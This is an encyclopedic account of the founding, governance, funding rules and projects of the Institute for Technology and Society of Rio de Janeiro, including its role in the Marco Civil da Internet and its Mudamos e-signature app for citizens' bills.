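# ITS Rio: the founding and development of the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro

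## What had the founders built at FGV before 2013?

The Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade do Rio, ITS Rio or ITS) is a non-profit research institute that works on technology policy, including internet law, privacy, copyright, digital tools for democracy and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Ronaldo Lemos, Carlos Affonso Souza, Sérgio Branco and several colleagues founded it in 2013. They came from the Center for Technology and Society (CTS-FGV) at the Rio law school of the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a private university and research foundation.

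### A research center in a new law school

CTS-FGV opened in 2003, when the law school itself was new. Its director, Lemos, explained the school's thinking to the news service Intellectual Property Watch three years later. According to New (2006), in *Centre Highlights Brazil's Leadership In IP, Free/Open Source Issues*, the school wanted research that would "help to think about Brazilian institutions in a long-term perspective", and it started with judicial reform and intellectual property. Lemos argued that intellectual property law governs access to knowledge, and that a developing country cannot plan far ahead without settling who gets that access.

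The center's mission was to study the legal, social and cultural consequences of new information and communication technologies. The staff ran a legal support group for free software (software that anyone may use, inspect and modify), studied free software regulation for the federal government, and prepared amendments to Brazilian copyright law. With partners in South Africa and Britain, they also studied businesses that give content away and make money in other ways. Some of the staff had come from industry. Carolina Rossini had been a lawyer for the Telefónica and Terra groups, and Antonio Cabral for the television network Globo. New's article relies on Lemos and on the center's own descriptions, so it is better evidence of the center's aims than of its achievements.

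### Creative Commons in Brazilian law

The center became known for its work on Creative Commons, a set of standard copyright licences published by an American non-profit of the same name. Copyright normally forbids copying without permission, so anyone who wants to reuse a song or a textbook has to find the owner and negotiate. An author who attaches a Creative Commons licence gives everyone permission in advance, provided they credit the author. The author may also forbid commercial use, forbid changes, or require adaptations to carry the same licence. Lemos, who also directed Creative Commons Brazil, told New that the point of the licences for developing countries was to remove most of the cost of getting permission.

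American lawyers had written the first licences for American law. Brazil's 1998 copyright act gives authors moral rights, such as the right to be named, which they cannot sign away. The Brazilian version therefore needed changes beyond translation to fit rights that the American text did not assume. In *Fomento da Fundação Ford a projetos direcionados ao acesso à informação*, a 2016 study of Ford Foundation grants, Rocha credits CTS-FGV with this work. She also links it to the federal government's use of the GNU General Public License, a widely used free-software licence, for its own programs.

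Brazil joined Creative Commons in 2003 as one of its first affiliates, according to the organisation's country page, *Brazil*. The Ministry of Culture adopted the licences with strong support from its minister at the time, the musician Gilberto Gil, but that support faded when the politics changed. The president's official blog and the scientific library SciELO also used the licences. ITS Rio's later page, *Creative Commons in Brazil*, credits the institute's own team with developing Creative Commons in the country. That is fair to Lemos personally, but CTS-FGV was the institution doing the work before 2013. Creative Commons later listed a team at each institution.

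### Cultura Livre and the Ford money

Cultura Livre ("free culture") was the center's long-running research project on culture, media and intellectual property in developing countries. Its main partner was the LINK Centre at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. Researchers followed copyright negotiations at the World Intellectual Property Organization in Geneva, wrote submissions on Brazil's copyright reform and proposed changes to a cybercrime bill. They also studied how people in Cidade de Deus, a poor district of Rio, consumed and produced media. The World Bank helped develop an online survey platform for that study.

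The Ford Foundation, an American philanthropy, had funded Cultura Livre since 2005, when, according to Rocha, it granted $249,157 for the network with Johannesburg. The foundation's *For the Center for Technology and Society's Cultura Livre project* lists a second grant of $299,860, approved in April 2009 for work from May 2009 to August 2011.

Foreign funders evidently mattered a great deal to the center's projects. New lists the projects' funders as Ford, the Open Society Initiative, Canada's International Development Research Centre and the Brazilian government, chiefly its science ministry. Rocha counts $990,287 from Ford to FGV as a whole between 2009 and 2011, for research on human rights and communication, and notes that Ford's gifts were small beside FGV's revenue. But FGV is a large institution, so that comparison doesn't show how much one center in its law school depended on foreign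 money. Neither Rocha nor Ford gives the center's total budget, so the foreign share of it remains unknown.

Rocha is wary of the relationship. She sees Ford as a key institution in spreading American cultural influence and its grants as a way to shape public policy, but she also notes that the recipients designed and carried out the projects themselves.

### The Marco Civil da Internet

The center is best known for its part in the Marco Civil da Internet, the 2014 law that sets out the rights and duties of internet users, companies and the state. The Marco Civil began as a response to Bill 84/1999, a contested cybercrime bill that Senator Eduardo Azeredo had taken over. Bragatto, Sampaio and Nicolás (2015), in *Inovadora e democrática. Mas e daí?*, count it among 26 proposals to regulate the internet in Brazil by December 2009.

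*Direito, Democracia e Cultura Digital* (Brito Cruz, 2015), a master's dissertation that draws on interviews with people at both the Ministry of Justice and CTS-FGV, gives the fullest account of what followed. Azeredo's 2006 text would have made users register in person, with copies of their documents, before going online. The version the Senate passed in 2008 dropped registration but required access providers to keep records of users' activity for three years and to pass reports of suspected crimes to the authorities. Lemos and his colleagues published legal analyses arguing that its loose definitions would criminalise everyday behaviour and that it would give investigators access to users' data without a court order. Opponents called it the "digital AI-5", after the 1968 decree with which the military dictatorship suspended civil liberties.

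Lemos had already proposed an alternative in mid-2007, when he argued in an article for the web portal UOL that Brazil should write civil rules for the internet, covering everyone's rights and responsibilities online, before it wrote criminal ones. The article attracted little notice at first. A petition against Azeredo's bill, organised by the activists João Caribé, Sergio Amadeu and André Lemos, added pressure, passing 25,000 signatures within days in July 2008 and reaching 160,000 by December. At a hearing in the Chamber of Deputies in November 2008, deputies and activists took up the idea of a civil law. In June 2009 President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva criticised the bill at a free-software forum in Porto Alegre and assigned the Ministry of Justice to prepare an alternative.

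The minister, Tarso Genro, had been a prominent figure in Porto Alegre's participatory budget, a scheme that lets residents help decide city spending. Participedia, a crowdsourced online collection of cases of public participation, traces the choice of a public consultation partly to him. The ministry's legislative office then approached CTS-FGV, and the two signed a technical cooperation agreement. According to Brito Cruz, the ministry chose CTS-FGV for practical reasons. No other Brazilian law school had a center of this kind, it had enough researchers to help with drafting, and its head had originally proposed the idea.

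They launched the consultation on 29 October 2009. Guilherme Almeida, the legislative office's chief of staff, recalled that the ministry's computing department expected to take two and a half years to deliver a site, so he opened a blog on a Ministry of Culture platform instead. In the first phase, which ran into December, the public commented on short texts about individual rights, the liability of internet companies and guidelines for government. The starting points were the Constitution and principles issued in 2009 by the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), which coordinates internet governance in the country. In the second phase, in April and May 2010, people commented on a draft bill article by article.

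| Participants | Citizens | Organisations | Diplomatic posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase | 118 | 15 | 0 | 133 |
| Second phase | 152 | 35 | 34 | 221 |
| In both phases | 16 | 7 | 0 | 23 |
| Different participants overall | 254 | 43 | 34 | 331 |

These figures are Brito Cruz's, except for the 221 participants in the second phase. He gives 245, but his breakdown adds up to 221, which also fits his overall total of 331. The diplomatic posts were Brazilian missions abroad, which reported on internet regulation in their host countries but offered no opinions on the bill.

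A few hundred people took part, in a country where tens of millions were online. *The Brazilian Civil Rights Framework for the Internet*, a content analysis of the debate, covers 2,095 comments from the consultation forum. *Marco Civil da Internet*, a set of slides by Molon, the deputy who steered the bill through the Chamber, gives a figure of 2,300 contributions. In Brito Cruz's data, two users wrote 541 comments, which would be about a quarter of the forum's total. He found that they had little influence on the final text, since they distrusted almost any regulation. Companies tended to send their views by e-mail, and private organisations generally wrote in the last days, leaving little time for anyone to answer them.

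One exchange did change the bill, and it is the best evidence that the consultation was more than a show. The draft made a platform liable for a user's post if it ignored a private request to remove it. Marcel Leonardi, a lawyer, objected that companies would play it safe by deleting anything that drew a complaint, in effect acting as judges. Marcelo Thompson, also a lawyer, replied that waiting for a judge would leave unlawful material online and flood the courts. He wanted the platform to forward the complaint to the user, who could then defend the post and take full responsibility for it. Partway through the second phase, the ministry sided with Leonardi and rewrote the article so that a platform would be liable only after disobeying a court order.

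The bill then spent more than a year inside the government. In June 2011 a Ministry of Justice official told a committee of the Senado Federal, the upper house of Congress, that the government's discussion of the bill was in its final stage, and it reached the Chamber of Deputies that August. Molon held seven hearings and seminars with 62 speakers and opened another online round. In 2012 Congress passed a much-reduced version of the cybercrime bill and a second cybercrime text that CTS-FGV preferred, but postponed the vote on the Marco Civil. Souza was a director of ITS by 2013, when he spoke at a Senado Federal hearing on the Marco Civil. The president signed it as Law 12,965 on 23 April 2014, according to the Internet Society (2015), an international non-profit.

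### Who wrote it?

Some biographies of Lemos call him the creator of the Marco Civil. Journalists have generally been more careful. Melo (2017), in *10 perguntas para Ronaldo Lemos*, called him one of those who conceived it, and Minozzo (2016), in the newspaper *Zero Hora*, called him one of its fathers. In ITS Rio's *Relatório Anual 2016* (2016), Souza wrote that nobody is the law's author, because it came out of many voices, but that "we are part of the group" that conceived it.

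"Creator" could mean the person who had the idea, drafted the text or decided what went into it. On the available evidence, the idea was Lemos's. Juliana Nolasco Ferreira's 2014 dissertation, which Brito Cruz quotes, drew on interviews and documents and identified Lemos as the one who got the proposal moving. Brito Cruz found that the ministry's team and the center's shaped most of the text together in frequent meetings, while the ministry alone settled the most contentious points. Almeida described the FGV researchers as consultants and said the final word "is and always was" the ministry's. Congress then revised the text.

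Most of these witnesses had ties to the people or institutions involved. Almeida had his own office's role to defend. Brito Cruz thanks both Lemos and Souza in his acknowledgements, and a Juliana Nolasco appears on the staff list in ITS's 2016 report. Fabro Steibel is on the same list. In an analysis cited in *Consultas públicas "online" e o marco digital no processo legislativo brasileiro*, he lists the center's earlier legal work as one of four things that made the consultation possible, along with the activists' campaign, a sympathetic government and officials who liked open drafting. Still, interviewees from the ministry and the center agreed on how they had divided the work, and Lemos (2012) himself, in a newspaper article published while the bill was before Congress, credited its text to a public consultation that the Ministry of Justice had conducted.

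Souza's wording is therefore accurate, except that "we" covers a team that later split. Brito Cruz's table of the main people involved lists Lemos, Souza and seven other researchers at CTS-FGV, but not Branco. Three of the seven (Luiz Moncau, Eduardo Magrani and Pedro Mizukami) appear in the CTS-FGV half of the later Creative Commons list.

### The method they took with them

By 2013 the founders had a settled way of working. They began with legal research, such as their analyses of the cybercrime bill and Magrani (2012), which appeared in *Relatório de Políticas de Internet*, a yearbook on Brazilian internet policy that CTS-FGV researchers wrote and CGI.br published. Where they could, they then opened a text to public debate and revised it in response. Foreign partners supplied money, comparisons with other countries and an audience. In 2009 the law school and the European University Institute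 held a seminar on human rights and new technologies, again with Ford's support, and the founders later presented the Marco Civil in cities from Hong Kong to Rome.

Souza's main lesson from the law was to trust participation, and he described Mudamos, ITS's later platform for public debate, as a continuation of that work. But the 2009 consultation was backed by a ministry that had a presidential mandate and the power to write the bill. A private institute could invite comments just as well, but it would have to persuade someone in government to use them.

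## How was ITS Rio founded, and who governs and pays for it?

In the institute's 2016 annual report, Lemos gave only the year of its founding, 2013. Job titles in news stories and biographies indicate a rough order of events.

### The move out of FGV

In January 2013 Lemos became a partner in charge of media and intellectual property work at Pereira Neto | Macedo Advogados, a Brazilian law firm. According to *Pereira Neto hires media and IP head* (Rowley, 2013), he planned to keep his professorship at FGV's law school. On 24 June BBC Brasil (2013) interviewed him about the street protests then spreading across the country, and introduced him as the coordinator of CTS-FGV and a representative of the MIT Media Lab, an American technology research laboratory. Unless the coordinator title was out of date, he still ran the FGV center in mid-2013.

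Branco taught civil law and intellectual property at FGV's law school from 2006 to 2013, according to the University of Geneva's short biography, *Sérgio Branco*. Souza had co-founded CTS-FGV and served as its vice-director, according to his entry in the Indian Centre for Internet and Society's *big data global south international workshop bios and photos*. In the 2016 report, all three men sign as "founder and director" of the new institute.

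In the same report, Lucia Nader, a human rights activist on the institute's board, referred to its "nearly three years" of work. If she wrote this in early 2016, that fits a start around mid-2013, though Lemos may have held posts at both institutions for a while.

The date of ITS Rio's first public event is uncertain. ITS named its series of free public talks, Varandas ITS, after the terrace of its penthouse office at Praia do Flamengo 100. An ITS Rio report says the series began in December 2013 and reached 21 events by the end of 2015. But the report's calendar lists 21 events starting on 6 February 2014, with a talk on cybersecurity by Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Either the calendar omits the first event or the December date is wrong.

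Lemos seems to have left the FGV center before he left the university. *Brazil Assumes Leadership in Future of Internet Governance*, a Global Issues news story from 25 April 2014, still calls him a professor at FGV's law school. But *An Online Bill of Rights in Brazil*, an Open Society Foundations interview from about the same time, describes him as formerly of CTS-FGV and now at ITS. These descriptions can both be right, since he could have left the center and continued teaching at the law school. A later profile, CopyrightX's *Ronaldo Lemos*, places him at the Rio de Janeiro State University (UERJ), where Souza also teaches.

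None of these accounts gives a reason for the departure. The closest is Souza's joke in the 2016 report that the founders, as good residents of Rio, met at the beach. He lists the beaches where they had worked as Copacabana, Botafogo and Flamengo. CTS-FGV's address was Praia de Botafogo 190, so the step from Botafogo to Flamengo matches the move from FGV to the new institute. He also dates the team's first subject, copyright, to 2003, ten years before ITS existed. The founders evidently saw the institute as a continuation of their work at FGV.

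### The center they left behind

CTS-FGV carried on without them, although it is unclear who took over as director. WordDisk's *Ronaldo Lemos*, a copy of an old Wikipedia article, names Nelson Jobim, a former Supreme Court justice, as Lemos's successor but cites no source. Sesc São Paulo (2014), a cultural and social organisation, described Luiz Moncau that October as the center's manager and a researcher there. Jobim could have held a more senior title, but the WordDisk article is not enough to establish that.

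The division of the old team is clearest in Creative Commons Brazil. An undated country page from Creative Commons, which mentions the protests of June 2013 as recent and looks ahead to 2014, lists two teams:

| CTS-FGV | ITS Rio |
|---|---|
| Luiz Moncau (public lead) | Ronaldo Lemos |
| Eduardo Magrani | Sérgio Branco |
| Mariana Giorgetti Valente | Fabro Steibel |
| Pedro Nicoletti Mizukami | Constance Albanel |

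The page lists only CTS-FGV as the affiliated institution, so the formal link stayed with FGV. Lemos still kept a leading role, and Global Issues called him the project's director in Brazil in April 2014. The FGV half of the team also changed in 2014, when, according to the University of St. Gallen, Valente became associate director of InternetLab, a law and technology research center in São Paulo.

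The two centers continued to have ties to the same organizations. In April 2014, CTS-FGV hosted an international workshop in São Paulo after NETmundial, a global meeting on internet governance. The workshop was part of a series run by the Network of Centers, an international group of research centers on internet and society, according to the World Trade Institute's *Multi-Stakeholder Internet Governance Models, Mechanisms and Issues* (2014). ITS sits on the network's executive committee. The Open Society Foundations, an American philanthropy, gave grants to both centers.

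The split did not end contact between the two groups, and people have moved between them. The FGV Direito Rio center's current page, *Center for Technology and Society*, lists Alexandre Costa Barbosa, a former senior researcher at ITS, as a fellow. It also credits one of the center's researchers, Walter Britto Gaspar, with a book on Creative Commons that appears under the same title among Branco's works. ITS has listed FGV among the universities where its team members teach. The old center now studies data protection, digital platforms and artificial intelligence, subjects that overlap heavily with those of ITS.

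### Mission, board and legal status

ITS Rio's *Keep the Internet Open* describes the institute's mission as ensuring that Brazil and the Global South (roughly, the world's developing countries) respond creatively and appropriately to the opportunities of digital technology, and that society shares the benefits widely. ITS does research, trains people and campaigns for policies that protect privacy, free expression and access to knowledge. One of its stated aims is "mobilizing progressive forces" to seize opportunities or resist threats. ITS therefore takes positions on policy, and its claim to be independent and nonpartisan is a claim to be free from political parties and funders.

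ITS is a non-profit association and is not part of a university. Columbia Global Centers' *ITS* describes it as an independent think tank, but the wording is so close to the institute's own that it adds little outside evidence. Leaving FGV gave the founders control over their program, but they had to raise the money and build the administration themselves. By early 2016 the staff list had 23 names, and Nader wrote that projects, investment and team size had all grown quickly.

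ITS Rio sets out its rules most fully in *ITS's Guidelines and Independence* (2017). An unpaid board makes the fundamental decisions, including what the institute works on and who runs it, and nominates its own new members. A second unpaid board oversees the finances, and an international accounting firm, which the guidelines do not name, audits the institute every year. Nader had already mentioned an outside audit in the 2016 report. Every activity must fit one of four permanent lines of research: rights, democracy, connectivity and innovation, and new methods of education.

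These arrangements give the directors someone to answer to, but they are less effective at keeping funders at a distance. When Nader wrote for the 2016 report, she was a fellow of the Open Society Foundations, which also funded ITS. A fellowship supports a person's own work and does not make her the foundation's delegate, and nothing suggests that Nader acted as one. But under the guidelines, "unpaid" means only that ITS does not pay board members, and they are not barred from taking money from its funders.

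Day-to-day management has changed since the founding. Steibel, who has a doctorate in communications from the University of Leeds and has worked on open government, is now executive director, according to the World Economic Forum's *Fabro Steibel*. Lemos is chief scientific officer, and recent biographies still describe Souza and Branco as directors.

ITS also reports that it has 501(c)(3) status, the main category of tax-exempt charity in American law. This helps because several of its supporters are American foundations, which can give more easily to a recognised charity. Luminate, a philanthropic organisation set up by eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam, classes ITS in its grant records as a "Foreign Public Charity Equivalent". US rules let a foundation treat a foreign group as a public charity if a qualified adviser concludes that the group would meet the American tests. ITS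 may well also have a ruling from the US tax authority, but Luminate's label does not prove that it does.

At the United Nations, ITS has special consultative status with the Economic and Social Council, which allows it to attend meetings and submit statements.

### The 20% rule

The most concrete safeguard is in the 2017 guidelines, which bar any funder from providing more than 20% of the institute's total budget. If grants were its only income, ITS would need at least five funders. The real minimum could be lower because ITS also earns course fees, which the guidelines call a significant and growing part of its funds. The limit is meant to let ITS survive the loss of any single funder, which also makes it easier for a director to refuse a funder's demands.

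The limit also means that the budget in any year must be at least five times what any one funder gives that year. In 2017 Luminate committed $575,000 over 24 months. If spread evenly, that is $287,500 a year, which fits the limit only if ITS had a yearly budget of at least $1,437,500. In 2019 Luminate committed another $900,000 over 36 months, or $300,000 a year, which requires a budget of at least $1.5 million.

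The grants may also have overlapped. Luminate gives the year of each commitment but not the month, so a two-year grant made in late 2017 could still have been running when the 2019 grant began. In 2021, when the three-year grant was probably still running, Luminate added $80,000 for a "rapid response" project. The table shows the smallest budget that would satisfy the rule in each case.

| Luminate funding in one year | Amount | Smallest yearly budget under the rule |
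|---|---|---|
| 2017 grant alone | $287,500 | $1,437,500 |
| 2019 grant alone | $300,000 | $1,500,000 |
| 2019 grant plus all of the 2021 money | $380,000 | $1,900,000 |
| 2017 and 2019 grants, both running for all of 2019 | $587,500 | $2,937,500 |

The last row is an extreme case that would apply only if the earlier grant started at the very end of 2017 or later and the second at the very start of 2019. Uneven payments would also change the figures, and so would the exchange rate, because a grant in dollars makes up a larger share of a budget in Brazilian reais when the real falls, as it did between 2017 and 2021.

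These are the budgets ITS would have needed, and its actual budgets may have differed. Checking whether ITS followed the rule would require its actual budget for each year and the amount each funder paid, but the guidelines include neither. They also do not specify whether the limit applies to each year separately or to a longer period. The annual audit could check compliance only if ITS asked the auditors to do so, because an ordinary audit tests whether the accounts are accurate. The guidelines do not mention a compliance check.

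The rule has another gap that better accounts would not close, because it limits each funder's share but not an industry's combined share. Five technology companies could each pay a fifth of the budget without breaking the rule. There is no sign that this happened at ITS, but because the institute works on technology regulation, the combined share of technology companies matters at least as much as the largest single grant.

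### Supporters and outside jobs

The 2016 report doesn't give enough information to work out that combined share. It lists 40 "funders and partners" alphabetically, without giving amounts or distinguishing those who paid from those who only worked with the institute. Google Brasil, Facebook and the online marketplace Mercado Livre appear alongside the Ford Foundation, the Open Society Foundations, the World Bank, universities and campaign groups. The list also includes Creative Commons and the Network of Centers, to which ITS belongs. It therefore doesn't show whether Google or Facebook funded ITS.

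The distinction mattered in December 2015, when a Brazilian court suspended Facebook's messaging service WhatsApp and journalists asked ITS for comment. The institute counted 15 stories that cited it. Lemos told the news site IDG Now that the block violated the Marco Civil and the Constitution, an argument that plainly suited Facebook. He had been arguing for strong legal protection of internet use since 2007, so his view can be explained without Facebook's support for ITS. Readers of those stories would still have had good reason to want to know about that support.

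On privacy, ITS took positions that were less convenient for its corporate supporters. It contributed to the public debate on a draft data protection law, and Lemos told the Open Society Foundations in 2014 that the lack of such laws was one of the main gaps still to fill. A general data protection law would also bind Google and Facebook. This is modest evidence that ITS did not simply follow its corporate supporters. It is only modest because supporting a law in principle is easier than opposing a funder on a specific clause.

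Funders can also influence an institute by choosing which questions to pay for, even if they don't interfere with its conclusions. The guidelines bar supporters from interfering in how ITS runs a project or in the results, but do not bar them from proposing the project. In 2015 the Lemann Foundation, a Brazilian education charity, invited ITS to coordinate a plan for better internet access in public schools. Luminate's 2017 grant was officially general funding, but its description mentions blockchain, algorithmic accountability and open data. The 2019 grant paid for a program on democracy and technology, disinformation and related subjects.

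Rocha worried about Ford's influence through its grants to FGV, but she also pointed out that the recipients designed the projects themselves. Both points apply to ITS Rio too. The institute's rule that all work must fit its four lines of research offers some protection against funders' influence, but the lines are broad enough to admit almost any project on technology.

The founders' outside work raises a separate problem that a limit on grants does not address. Lemos's duties at Pereira Neto included legal opinions on complex media and technology cases. His firm later worked with the consultancy McKinsey and the research center CPQD on Brazil's national plan for the internet of things (everyday objects and machines with an internet connection). The national development bank and the science ministry commissioned the study, according to WordDisk, and Lemos drafted its section on regulation.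 He is now a partner at Rennó Penteado, a firm that specialises in technology, and RioMarket's *Carlos Affonso Souza* lists Souza as a partner there too. Many law professors in Brazil also practise, which gives them practical knowledge of how regulation operates. But two of the three founders may therefore have clients with a stake in the laws on which their institute gives advice, and the 2017 guidelines contain no rule about this.

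Lemos also sits on Meta's Oversight Board, according to the World Economic Forum's *Ronaldo Lemos*. He joined its first group of members in May 2020. The board reviews decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook, about what users may post, and it can overrule the company in individual cases. Meta funds the board through a trust, which is meant to keep the company from pressuring members. His role is therefore closer to an outside judge's than to an adviser's or lobbyist's. Still, a founder of ITS holds a continuing position in a system that Meta created and finances, while the rules for platforms such as Facebook remain one of the institute's main subjects.

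## What did ITS Rio do in research, teaching and civic technology?

ITS Rio has worked in policy research, teaching and civic technology, which is software intended to help citizens take part in public decisions. All three were under way by 2015. Their relative weight changed, but they overlapped. In 2015, for instance, ITS organised talks about the digital currency Bitcoin and taught a ten-class online course on it. Two years later it used blockchain, the record-keeping technology behind Bitcoin, in an app for signing bills.

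ITS Rio's 2016 annual report is the fullest account of the early years. It records more than 30 publications since the founding and, for 2015, more than 175 press stories that quoted or mentioned the team. Individual projects show what the work achieved better than these figures, which measure activity.

### Studies that became demands

In June 2015 Anatel, Brazil's telecommunications regulator, was considering whether to block mobile phones that it had not certified. ITS and Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, wrote a study opposing the idea. Blocking the phones would require checking each handset's IMEI, the number that identifies it on a network. The two organisations warned that this would create an enormous database that the authorities could use for mass surveillance. They also pointed out that many poorer Brazilians could get online only by mobile phone. They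 concluded that blocking was out of proportion to the problem and would harm privacy, free expression and access to the internet.

They wrote the study for general readers, published it and filed it formally with Anatel. The regulator replied that it was still analysing the situation and would inform users before taking any measure. ITS credits the study with making Anatel state a position and with drawing public attention to the issue. The first claim is fair, since Anatel did answer, but the regulator promised only to warn users and could still block the phones afterwards.

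The school plan that ITS coordinated for the Lemann Foundation proposed a national pact with targets and a new division of responsibilities between levels of government. School communities then pointed out gaps in an existing program, Banda Larga nas Escolas ("broadband in schools"). In a second study, ITS counted the schools that should already have been connected under the program but were still offline. It filed this study with Anatel too, and demanded closer supervision of the program's contract. The annual report doesn't give the number of schools or mention any reply from Anatel.

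In both cases ITS took a study to Anatel, the agency with the power to act. This put the institute's argument on the official record, but there is no evidence that Anatel changed course.

Work that ITS did with a government could be put to use more directly. Rio Grande do Sul, a southern state, was building a single login for public services and online consultations, which would let it link separate databases about the same person. The state needed terms of use and a privacy policy, and ITS helped write them with the World Bank and the American consultancy Robinson + Yu.

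ITS has also tried to influence companies' practices. It joined the Global Network Initiative as a civil society member. The initiative is an alliance of technology companies, civil society groups, investors and academics concerned with privacy and free expression. In the initiative's undated announcement, Souza hoped that ITS could bridge different perspectives. Membership gives ITS regular access to companies, but this doesn't show that any of them changed a policy.

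### Talks, fellows and courses

The Varandas talks were the institute's most open form of teaching. Guests spoke informally about their work, then took questions from an audience of students, researchers, journalists and managers. Subjects included cybersecurity, virtual reality, fashion law and the limits of humour. Molon discussed the Marco Civil there in March 2014, about six weeks before it became law.

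Márlon Reis, a judge who spoke at the Varandas in July 2015, became a collaborator. He had helped lead the campaign for the Clean Slate Law, which bars politicians with certain convictions from standing for office. The same month as his talk, he and Lemos published an article arguing that citizens had a constitutional right to support bills over the internet. Reis was later a guest researcher for ITS Rio's *Projetos de lei de iniciativa popular no Brasil* (2017), a study of bills proposed by citizens.

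The Global Policy Fellowship brought foreign researchers to ITS for four weeks. They worked with the team in Rio, travelled to São Paulo and Brasília to meet politicians, activists and companies, and presented their own research at a Varanda. Thirteen people, ten of them women, took part in 2014 and 2015. The annual report describes them as coming from Latin America, Europe and Asia, but its list of their home institutions includes none in Latin America. Seven worked in the United States, and only one, from India's Centre for Internet and Society, worked in the Global South. The early fellowship therefore did more to explain Brazil to researchers from rich countries than to connect developing countries with one another. The program has continued, and by July 2026 ITS Rio's home page had announced that year's selection results.

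ITS taught online from 2014, with live classes in which students could ask the teachers questions. Its best-known course is CopyrightX, a twelve-week introduction to American copyright law that it has offered with Harvard Law School and the state university UERJ. In 2015 ITS and UERJ also taught intellectual property to master's students with Sciences Po, the French university. The annual report's calendar for 2014 to 2016 lists eight courses, including one on applying the Marco Civil and one on copyright online.

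The calendar has no enrolment figures, but growing income from course fees is indirect evidence of demand. ITS Rio's teaching has since become more formal, and its 2026 home page lists a specialisation in digital law under a separate postgraduate heading.

### Mudamos as a debate site

Mudamos ("we change") began in 2015 as a website where anyone could register and discuss a public issue. According to *Mudamos*, an entry in the LATINNO database of democratic innovations in Latin America, people first answered questions and agreed or disagreed with one another's answers. In the second phase, experts analysed the contributions and wrote a report, which ITS meant to deliver to the relevant officials. An ombudsperson and a transparency committee were meant to keep the process honest.

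The site drew more than 2,500 registrations in its first year. Registering is easier than contributing, so this number can't be compared directly with the 331 participants in the Marco Civil consultation. ITS wanted to run several debates at once, but by January 2017 the site had hosted only two, on political reform and public security.

Konopacki and Lima, in *A Reforma Política debatida a partir de uma plataforma*, describe the first debate as a participatory process run by civil society. Being run by civil society was also its weakness, because no official had to act on a report from Mudamos.

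Marco Konopacki joined ITS in 2016 and led its democracy and technology team. He had previously worked on public participation at the Ministry of Justice, as he recalls in the acknowledgements of his doctoral thesis, *Inteligência coletiva e democracia* (2021). Under him, Mudamos became a tool for exercising a right that legislatures were legally required to respect.

### A right that was hard to use

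Brazilian citizens can submit a bill to the Chamber of Deputies if at least 1% of the national electorate supports it. Under Article 61 of the Constitution, the supporters must come from at least five states and make up at least 0.3% of the voters in each. Santos (2024), in *Ciberdemocracia e lei por iniciativa popular digital no Brasil*, an independent case study of the app, gives an electorate of 147,306,275 for the 2018 election, which means a bill needed 1,473,063 supporters.

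The rule about states prevents a populous state such as São Paulo from proposing national laws alone. It is much easier to meet than the national total, since a state with 10 million voters needs only 30,000 supporters. Founding a political party took only about 500,000 signatures, according to *Citizens' Draft Bills for the Strengthening of Open Government Principles*, a paper by ITS staff (Konopacki, Albu and colleagues, 2018).

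The Chamber's rules also require each supporter's signature, full name, address and voter registration details, and Congress had no practical way to check more than a million paper entries. Sympathetic legislators therefore introduced citizens' bills as their own. Four became law this way, including the Clean Slate Law in 2010. As of 2018, according to Konopacki and colleagues, Congress had not passed any bill formally as a popular initiative.

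Cities were a more realistic target. The Constitution sets the municipal threshold at 5% of voters, or 300 people in a town with 6,000 voters.

### How the app records a signature

ITS launched the app in March 2017, according to Konopacki and colleagues, or in April, according to ITS Rio's *Mudamos*. It paid for the work with an award from the Google Impact Challenge. Google therefore did fund ITS, but neither account gives the amount needed to check the award against the 20% limit.

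Santos describes how a user signs up. The app asks for a taxpayer number, an e-mail address and a password, then for a full name, date of birth and voter registration number. It also asks for the phone's location and a postcode, and confirms the phone number by text message. The app allows one signature per taxpayer number on each bill.

Each signature relies on a pair of mathematically linked keys. The private key stays on the user's phone and creates the signature. Anyone can use the public key to check that the matching private key created the signature, but not to forge one.

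ITS then gathers the signatures for each bill into a list and registers it in a blockchain. ITS says it does this daily, but the Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry, *Mudamos signature collection app*, lists the frequency as weekly. A blockchain is a shared record made of blocks, each containing a digital fingerprint of the block before it. Changing an old block changes its fingerprint, which then no longer matches the copy in the next block, so others can detect the change. The public can download a partly anonymised list and check it with a tool on the Mudamos website, while the legislature receives the full details. ITS also published the app's code.

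The design protects the list well against later tampering, but it is less convincing as proof that the person holding the phone is the voter. Someone who knew another person's taxpayer and voter numbers might be able to sign in that person's name, and the blockchain would then preserve the false entry. Santos considered the app more trustworthy than paper but did not test its security himself. Paper is a low standard because officials can check signatures only by comparing handwriting one signature at a time.

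A stricter option was ICP-Brasil, the government's system of digital certificates, which ties a person's electronic signature to an identity that an approved authority has confirmed. But very few Brazilians had such a certificate, so requiring one would have defeated the app's purpose.

ITS defended its approach in a 2020 legal opinion, *Parecer sobre assinaturas eletrônicas em projetos de lei de iniciativa popular*. The Constitution requires that voters "subscribe" to a bill, which in Portuguese can mean either supporting or signing it. For cities, it requires only a "manifestation" of voters' will. ITS argued that this wording does not require ink on paper, and that a legislature's internal rules cannot narrow a constitutional right. It also opposed giving certificate companies a captive market. The argument about wording is strong, but it shows only that electronic support is permissible.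 Each legislature still has to decide what proof of identity is enough.

### What legislatures did with the signatures

João Pessoa, the capital of Paraíba, was the first city to adopt the app officially, in May 2017. A 2015 city law already allowed electronic signatures, but the city had no secure tool for collecting them. The law also lowered the signature threshold to 0.5% of voters, although the Constitution sets a minimum of 5%, and Konopacki and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. In October 2017 the city and ITS held an event where residents turned ideas into draft bills and councillors helped improve them. CriptoFácil, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that the council takes up every bill voted on in the app. That would be a real effect, but the claim is sweeping and the source is weak, and none of these accounts identifies a law that began in the app.

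The first hard test came in the Federal District, which contains Brasília. Two watchdog groups, the Instituto de Fiscalização e Controle and the Observatório Social de Brasília, sponsored a bill called Câmara+Barata ("cheaper chamber") to cut the district legislature's expenses. They submitted it in October 2018 with paper and Mudamos signatures. The legislature rejected all the electronic signatures and shelved the bill the following February, according to *Câmara do DF arquiva projeto de iniciativa popular que reduz gastos* (2019), a story on the political news site Congresso em Foco.

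| Signatures | Submitted | Accepted by the legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | 20,240 | 19,418 |
| Mudamos | 2,184 | 0 |
| Total | 22,424 | 19,418 |
| Legal minimum | 20,843 | 20,843 |

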